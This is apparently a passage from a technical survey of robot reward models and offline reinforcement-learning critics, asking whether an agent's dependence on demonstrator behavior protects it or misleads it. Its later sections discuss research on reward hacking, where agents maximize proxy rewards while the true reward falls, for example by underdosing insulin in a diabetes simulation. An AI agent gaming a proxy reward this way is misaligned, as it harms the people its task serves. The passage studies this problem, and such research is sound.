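*Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (Verghese and Atkeson, 2026) trains a model to learn how points on the relevant objects move from one frame to the next, instead of transferring the human value. The robot gets a reward when the objects in front of it move in a similar direction, and a standard algorithm learns the long-term value from the robot's own attempts. A hesitation therefore affects only the reward for that moment, not the value of every earlier frame. The robot started with ten demonstrations of its own, and an hour of practice raised its success rate on one task by more than 30%. The model still learns how people tend to move objects, so it can reward a motion that the robot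 cannot finish.

### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Newer reward models build on large networks trained on images and text, but many still label progress by elapsed time. These labels assume that later states are closer to completion, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*. *Large Reward Models* (2026) applies such labels at 11 evenly spaced moments in recordings from 24 sources, two of which are first-person human video.

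Robometer and RoboReward, both from 2026, are among the best-documented models.

| | Robometer | RoboReward |
|---|---|---|
| Training video | Over a million robot and human recordings | About 45,000 scored examples from robots |
| Progress label | Fraction of a successful recording that has passed | A grade from 1 to 5 for the final state |
| Artificial failures | Rewound videos and mismatched instructions | Shortened videos and mismatched instructions |
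| Real failures | Compared with successes, without progress labels | Graded by people |

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict which of two videos completes the task better, because a failed attempt has no obvious percentage of progress. The model receives a fixed number of frames so that it cannot judge quality by length. *Robometer* also looks for the point where the task ends, since operators sometimes keep recording afterwards. These steps remove some effects of recording length, but a pause in the middle of a demonstration still changes the labels around it.

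The ablation tested what a model learns from time labels alone. The first column below measures how closely scores rise with time in successful videos. The second measures how well final scores rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts. In both columns, 1 is perfect.

| Training | Agreement with time | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
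| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Ranking quality doubled while agreement with time hardly changed, so good scores on successful demonstrations are weak evidence that a model can recognize failure.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, label videos with grades rather than elapsed time. To create failures, they pair a successful video with a different instruction or cut the video short. Another model then checks that the grade fits the video. Without these artificial failures, the smaller RoboReward model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 grades.

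The larger version also served as the reward for a real robot arm. It raised success from 5% to 50% at moving a toy and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. When a person judged success, the robot reached 75% and 90%.

In a separate comparison, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used each model to train a robot that started at 20% success on a single-stage task. Success rose to 85% with Robometer and 55% with the smaller RoboReward model, which often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object.

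### When progress is lost

Scores that simply rise with time look good until a robot undoes its work. To test this, Liang, Lin and colleagues gathered 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies, including natural failures and recoveries. Annotators marked when the robot met each condition of the task and when a condition it had met no longer held. The table gives results for three of the 27 evaluators and for a clock that does not use the video. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, received frames from the whole video in order.

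| Evaluator | Agreement with time in successes | Ranking of attempts | Share of losses detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% |
| RoboReward, smaller version | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% |

Elapsed time alone scores higher than every model on agreement with time, but it is useless for everything else. On videos where progress reversed or the task stayed unfinished, nearly two thirds of the evaluators usually followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. The evaluators did especially badly on wrong placements, because putting an object in the wrong place looks like progress unless the model checks the instruction. Robometer did better when a robot lost progress it had already made, detecting more than half of those cases.

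These measured failures do not show that the models inherited particular habits from their demonstrators. Time labels are a plausible cause of Robometer's failures, but they cannot explain RoboReward's, which Liang, Lin and colleagues attribute to grades too coarse to register most changes. GPT-6.1 Sol, which is not a specialized progress model, also missed most losses. The benchmark also varied what the robots did in the test, not how the people in the training data behaved. Testing for inherited habits would require training the same model twice, for example with and without long pauses in otherwise identical demonstrations.

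Some recent methods change the labels directly. *Event2Reward* still uses elapsed time to measure progress in successful recordings, but also learns from stalls, setbacks and recoveries in real failed attempts. *Yuheng* (2026) replaces elapsed time with labels based on the meaning of each stage and compares the robot's progress with reference images. Such labels could remove the effect of a demonstrator's pauses on the reward, but not necessarily the effect of a habitual order of steps.

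## Does dependence on the demonstrator protect or mislead?

The examples so far mostly treat the demonstrator's influence on a value as an error to remove. It could also be a safeguard. If people who start down a corridor nearly always turn back, something may be wrong with the corridor, and an agent that avoids it is better off even without knowing the reason. The case for keeping the dependence rests on three premises:

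1. The critic gives low scores to actions that the demonstrator did not follow through to the goal.
2. An agent that maximizes the score therefore stays close to demonstrated behavior.
3. Demonstrated behavior is acceptable.

If all three hold, the agent behaves acceptably although nobody has written down what that means.

The premise about low scores follows from the definition of the behavior value, but a low score marks only actions after which the demonstrator did not go on to the goal. An action that the demonstrator usually avoided can still score high. At B in the fork, the step to G has a behavior value of 1, although the demonstrator took it on only 5% of visits to B. Similarly, if pressing a button leads to the goal, a demonstrator who declines to press it 19 times out of 20 does not lower its score.

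### Strong regularization leads back to the behavior value

The best theoretical support for the argument comes from offline methods that were designed to be cautious. Critic regularization adds a penalty that lowers the values of actions the policy favors and raises the values of recorded ones. Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues (2023), in *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that with a penalty weight of 1, the critic converges to

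Q^β(s, a) · β(a | s) / π(a | s),

where π is the policy in training. The method takes its next actions from π, yet it ends up with the behavior policy's value, multiplied by a ratio that shrinks when π takes an action more often than the demonstrator did. Maximizing the logarithm of this critic gives the same policy as one step of improvement on Q^β with a penalty for leaving the recorded actions.

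Suppose the data at A contain equally many left and right turns, and the policy being trained turns left 90% of the time. The regularized values are then 0.045 × 0.5/0.9 = 0.025 for left and 0.81 × 0.5/0.1 = 4.05 for right, which pushes the policy back toward the detour. The policy settles at 5.3% left turns, where the two values are equal. An action that never occurs in the data has β = 0, so it gets no probability.

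The proof assumes finite tables, exact training targets, a cross-entropy loss and a policy that uses only recorded actions. A goal-conditioned version applies to C-learning, where the value is that of the behavior policy averaged over all goals.

Experiments with standard methods, which violate some of these assumptions, showed similar behavior. In one grid, a state with a reward of −10 lay next to a state with a reward of +1, and a random policy collected the data. Near the good state, both the one-step policy and a standard regularized method with a moderate penalty moved away from it. Whether this is excessive caution depends on the agent. A random walker next to the bad state will often step into it, and an agent with unreliable motors might too, but a precise agent could collect the reward.

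In another grid, the dataset was a single ten-step route to the goal. An unregularized method overestimated the value of actions missing from the data and left the route, while both cautious methods followed it. Eysenbach and colleagues also found that one-step values underestimated the policy's actual returns on all four benchmark datasets they tested, whereas the regularized critic overestimated them on two.

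These results support the argument for a one-step method with a penalty, but unseen actions are ruled out by the factor β(a | s), not by the behavior value. An unseen action may have a high behavior value, which the critic can estimate only by extrapolation.

The behavior-cloning term in the offline contrastive method is a weaker safeguard than β, because it hardly penalizes a small probability on unseen actions. If the policy shifts a small probability ε to an unseen action, the objective loses λε from the cloning term and gains (1−λ)ε times the amount by which the action's score exceeds the policy's average. At λ = 0.1, the shift improves the objective whenever that amount is more than 0.11.

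### Ranking goals and ranking actions

Without such a penalty, only the critic can keep an agent near the data. Singh tested this with best-of-K selection, in which the agent draws K candidate actions and takes the one with the highest score.

Contrastive training compares goals for a fixed state and action, but best-of-K selection compares actions for a fixed state and goal. A direct step and a detour may both fit the intended goal better than they fit an unrelated goal, so a critic can pass every goal-comparison test and still score the detour higher than the direct step. Singh's contrastive critics scored 0.96 to 1.00 on goal-comparison tests, where 1 is perfect, although on one maze the score fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when the alternative goal came from a trajectory that passed close to the current state.

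In Singh's two-dimensional problem with known values, all recorded actions and the best action for every test goal lay inside a small disk, but the candidate actions came from a wider area. The table compares the inner-product critic with two other critics and random choice by average loss in value relative to the best candidate.

| Selector | Loss in value | Choices outside the disk |
|---|---|---|
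| TD critic | 0.078 | 1% |
| Random choice | 0.570 | 71% |
| Contrastive critic, cosine score | 0.644 | 60% |
| Contrastive critic, inner product | 0.978 | 94% |

With the inner-product critic, the agent chose actions outside the disk of demonstrated actions more often than expected by chance. With the critic trained by TD, which therefore estimated a value other than the demonstrator's, the agent almost always chose actions inside the disk. The cosine critic's results varied too much between runs to distinguish them from chance.

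Searching over more candidates increases the risk of choosing one that the critic overrates. If 1% of candidates fall in an overrated region, a pool of 16 has a 15% chance of containing at least one of them, and a pool of 256 has a 92% chance. In the experiment, larger pools raised the contrastive critics' scores for the chosen candidates but lowered those candidates' true value. These errors come from training rather than from the behavior value itself, but the argument that dependence on the demonstrator protects against bad choices has to hold for trained networks.

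In a point maze, Singh drew 64 candidates from a model that imitated the recorded behavior. This model provided the protection, because nearly any choice among its candidates stayed close to the data. The inner-product critic still ranked the candidates poorly. Its agreement with a reference ranking was 0.41, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.90 for the TD critic. Changing only the training objective from contrastive to TD raised the agreement to 0.70, while a more flexible network with the contrastive objective reached just 0.46.

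Poor ranking did little harm when the agent acted on it. Singh executed each chosen action for one step and then let the same policy finish every attempt. The TD critic's choice raised the discounted return by 0.012 over a random candidate, and the inner-product critic's choice raised it by 0.007, a difference that could be noise. Choosing every action this way might have a larger effect, but the experiment did not test that.

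The maze evidence is also weak because its reference ranking came from value networks of the same family as the TD critic. The point maze was the only task where those networks agreed well enough to provide a reference ranking. The two-dimensional problem avoids this weakness because its values are exact, but most of its candidates were outside the data by design.

### Close in actions, far away in outcomes

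An explicit penalty can supply the closeness that the critic does not, but it matters what the penalty measures. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied agents that maximize a proxy, a stand-in for the reward people really want. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r > 0 over the states and actions that a base policy visits. If the new policy visits nothing that the base policy never visits, then

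true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1−r²) · χ²)].

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations. The divergence χ² is zero when the two policies visit the same states and actions equally often, and it grows quickly when the new policy often visits ones that the base policy rarely visited. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward improves by at least 0.5. At χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

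The cloning term for contrastive policies penalizes differences between actions. Such a penalty gives no comparable guarantee, because small changes at each step can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy reward put too much weight on the price of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose left the healthy range. The best penalties on actions left the true reward at −73,400, slightly below the base policy's −72,600. A penalty on the states and actions visited raised it to −47,600, and with no penalty it was −599,000.

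An agent can also stay close to an imitation of the demonstrator without staying close to the demonstrator. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out that a careful imitator in an unfamiliar situation has to give some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, because it cannot rule them out. An agent can then take such an action with little penalty. They prove that for an idealized imitator this problem shrinks extremely slowly as the number of demonstrations grows. They propose instead an imitator that asks for help when uncertain, but the exact method requires too much computation to run.

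### Acceptable to whom, and for which goal?

Even matching the demonstrator perfectly helps only if the demonstrations are worth copying. Suppose an operator carries full cups across a desk, over an open laptop. This route takes three steps and ends in a spill 2% of the time, while going around takes five steps and never fails. At γ = 0.9, the behavior values are 0.98 × 0.81 = 0.794 and 0.656, so the critic scores the laptop route higher, and a policy that follows it would repeat the operator's bad habit. The optimal values are the same as the behavior values here. Both count a spill only as a failure to deliver the cup, so the spill rate would have to exceed 19% before going around had the higher value.

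The guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues prove has the same limit, because it compares the agent with the base policy. Their definition of reward hacking does too, because it requires the agent's true reward to fall below the base policy's. Under this definition, an agent that spills as often as its operator is not reward hacking. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, a 2026 follow-up, keeps the definition.

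Other habits are harmless and serve only the demonstrator's convenience. An operator might drive a robot along the left wall because the camera shows that side better, and abandon most trips that start on the right. The critic then undervalues the right side for every later agent, including one with a better camera.

Behavior that is acceptable in the demonstrator's situation can also be unacceptable in the agent's. In the windy corridor, every demonstrator reached the goal, but a learner that copied them without sensing the wind ended up in the lava half the time. Pooling data across goals causes a related problem. The goal-conditioned theorem by Eysenbach and colleagues penalizes departures from the average behavior policy, so an agent pursuing one goal may use any action the demonstrator took for another. For example, if a cleaner disinfects a pot by pouring bleach into it, that action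 becomes part of the data for an agent making soup.

### The flower bed

The opposing argument is that the critic is simply wrong about how to reach the goal. At the fork, the demonstrator usually just wanted to go somewhere else, so an agent that avoids B takes an extra step without being any safer.

One argument for the dependence is that the demonstrator may have had a reason for its choices. In the shortcut test for TD InfoNCE, 95% of the recorded trajectories followed a long path, and the TD agent found the short one. If the short path crossed a flower bed, the detour would be the only evidence in the data that the flowers mattered, and the TD agent would trample them.

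Demonstrators may avoid a short path because it runs through flowers. This is a good objection to finding shortcuts, but it only weakly supports using the behavior value. An exact Monte Carlo critic assigns 0.729 to the four-step path and 0.387 to the ten-step path, so it would also send the agent through the flowers. People's preference shows in how often they chose each path, and the behavior value doesn't reflect this because it is conditioned on the choice.

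A policy that weights each action's value by its frequency does use this evidence. It takes the short path with probability

0.05 × 0.729 / (0.05 × 0.729 + 0.95 × 0.387) ≈ 9%.

That is still almost twice the walkers' own rate. The behavior value itself would protect the flowers only if people often started across the bed and turned back. If 95% of those who started across turned back and never reached the goal, the value of the short path would fall to about 0.036. It would fall by the same amount if they had turned back for a reason unrelated to the flowers, such as answering the phone.

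Sikand, Rabiee and colleagues (2021) deliberately used the inference about flower beds in a robot navigation method, described in *Visual Representation Learning for Preference-Aware Path Planning*. They recorded people driving a robot and, for each drive, computed a shorter, obstacle-free path between the same endpoints. If ground on the shorter path was far enough from the actual path, they treated it as ground the driver had avoided. They then trained a network to assign this ground a higher cost than the ground the robot had crossed.

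On four outdoor routes, the robot needed no human interventions, while a planner that classified terrain with a pretrained network averaged two to four per run. When the robot met gravel, which it had not been taught to avoid, three new demonstrations totaling 47 seconds corrected its behavior.

The learned cost is separate from the cost of distance, whereas a behavior value mixes the two, so the robot can still look for the shortest route over acceptable ground. But the method assumes that people take the shorter path unless they dislike the ground. If a driver went the long way out of habit, the robot would learn to avoid an acceptable lawn.

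### Why behavior alone cannot settle it

At least three explanations fit the walkers' behavior.

| Explanation | What the walkers want | How they choose | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | To arrive without harming the flowers | They usually plan well | Take the long path |
| Habit | To arrive soon | They usually repeat a familiar route | Take the short path |
| Error | To arrive soon | Most believe the short path is blocked | Take the short path |

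Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this ambiguity is general. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner that turns the reward into behavior. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. For example, the walkers' behavior is consistent with wanting to trample the flowers and reliably failing to do so. The result assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more recordings cannot remove the ambiguity.

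Preferring simple explanations does not remove the ambiguity either. Saying that a person wants nothing and just behaves this way is about as simple as describing the behavior itself. Reversing both the reward and the planner barely lengthens a description, so we cannot use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these degenerate ones, but their arguments for this are informal and they state it as a conjecture.

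They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are about what people tend to want or how they tend to go wrong. Even a modest assumption makes more observation useful. For example, an observer who assumes that habits do not respond to flowers can look at what people do in winter, when the bed is empty. Walkers who switch to the short path probably cared about the flowers, and those who still go around probably did not. No method can apply this test to a dataset recorded only in summer.

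### Evidence beyond the demonstrations

The most direct remedy is to state the constraint. If the agent may not enter the flower bed, the best route is the long path. At the fork, where no rule applies, the best route is still the short one. Neither the behavior value nor an unconstrained optimal value gets both cases right, but an optimal value computed under the stated constraints does.

People can also state preferences in degrees. In *STERLING* (2023), an operator ranks groups of terrain images, and a network turns the ranking into a score for each kind of ground. *Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning* (2025) lets the user change the preferences while the robot is in use and say how strong they are, so the robot will take a longer detour around grass if the user strongly dislikes it than if the dislike is mild. These preferences cover only what someone thought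 to mention, so a ranking of grass and gravel gives the robot no information about whether to avoid laptops.

Corrections can fill some of those gaps, because they come when the agent does something nobody foresaw. If a person stops the robot at the edge of the flower bed, habit is a much less likely explanation than it was for the walkers, because the person had to interrupt a route that would have reached the goal. But for some mistakes, even the first correction comes too late.

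Labeled failures work in a similar way. If the recordings mark each spill as a failure with a penalty, an agent can weigh a 2% risk to the laptop against two extra steps. Labels could also show whether the trips from B to X were accidents or successful trips to another goal, which the fork's critic can't tell. All of these signals still need interpretation, since people can mislabel an attempt or correct a robot for no good reason, but they narrow the possible explanations because they give information about the outcome as well as the route.

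### When each side is right

Dependence on the demonstrator protects the agent when it would face the same difficulties as the demonstrator. If the trips through B ended at X because the floor there is slippery, 0.045 is the right value for a left turn, and an agent that assumes it can do better will fall. The protection also requires a limit on how far the states the agent visits can drift from the data, and demonstrators who behaved acceptably with the same goal and information as the agent. Under those conditions, a cautious one-step method is a reasonable choice, especially where a mistake would do serious harm and the constraints are not yet known.

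The dependence misleads when demonstrators left a route for reasons that do not apply to the agent, such as another errand, a pause or a poor camera. It can also make people overconfident if they rely on the contrastive score alone, because a trained critic can give high scores to actions far outside the data, and even an exact critic does not account for what the demonstrators chose not to start. Where people can state the constraints and check the results, it is better to estimate what the agent itself can achieve and enforce the constraints separately.
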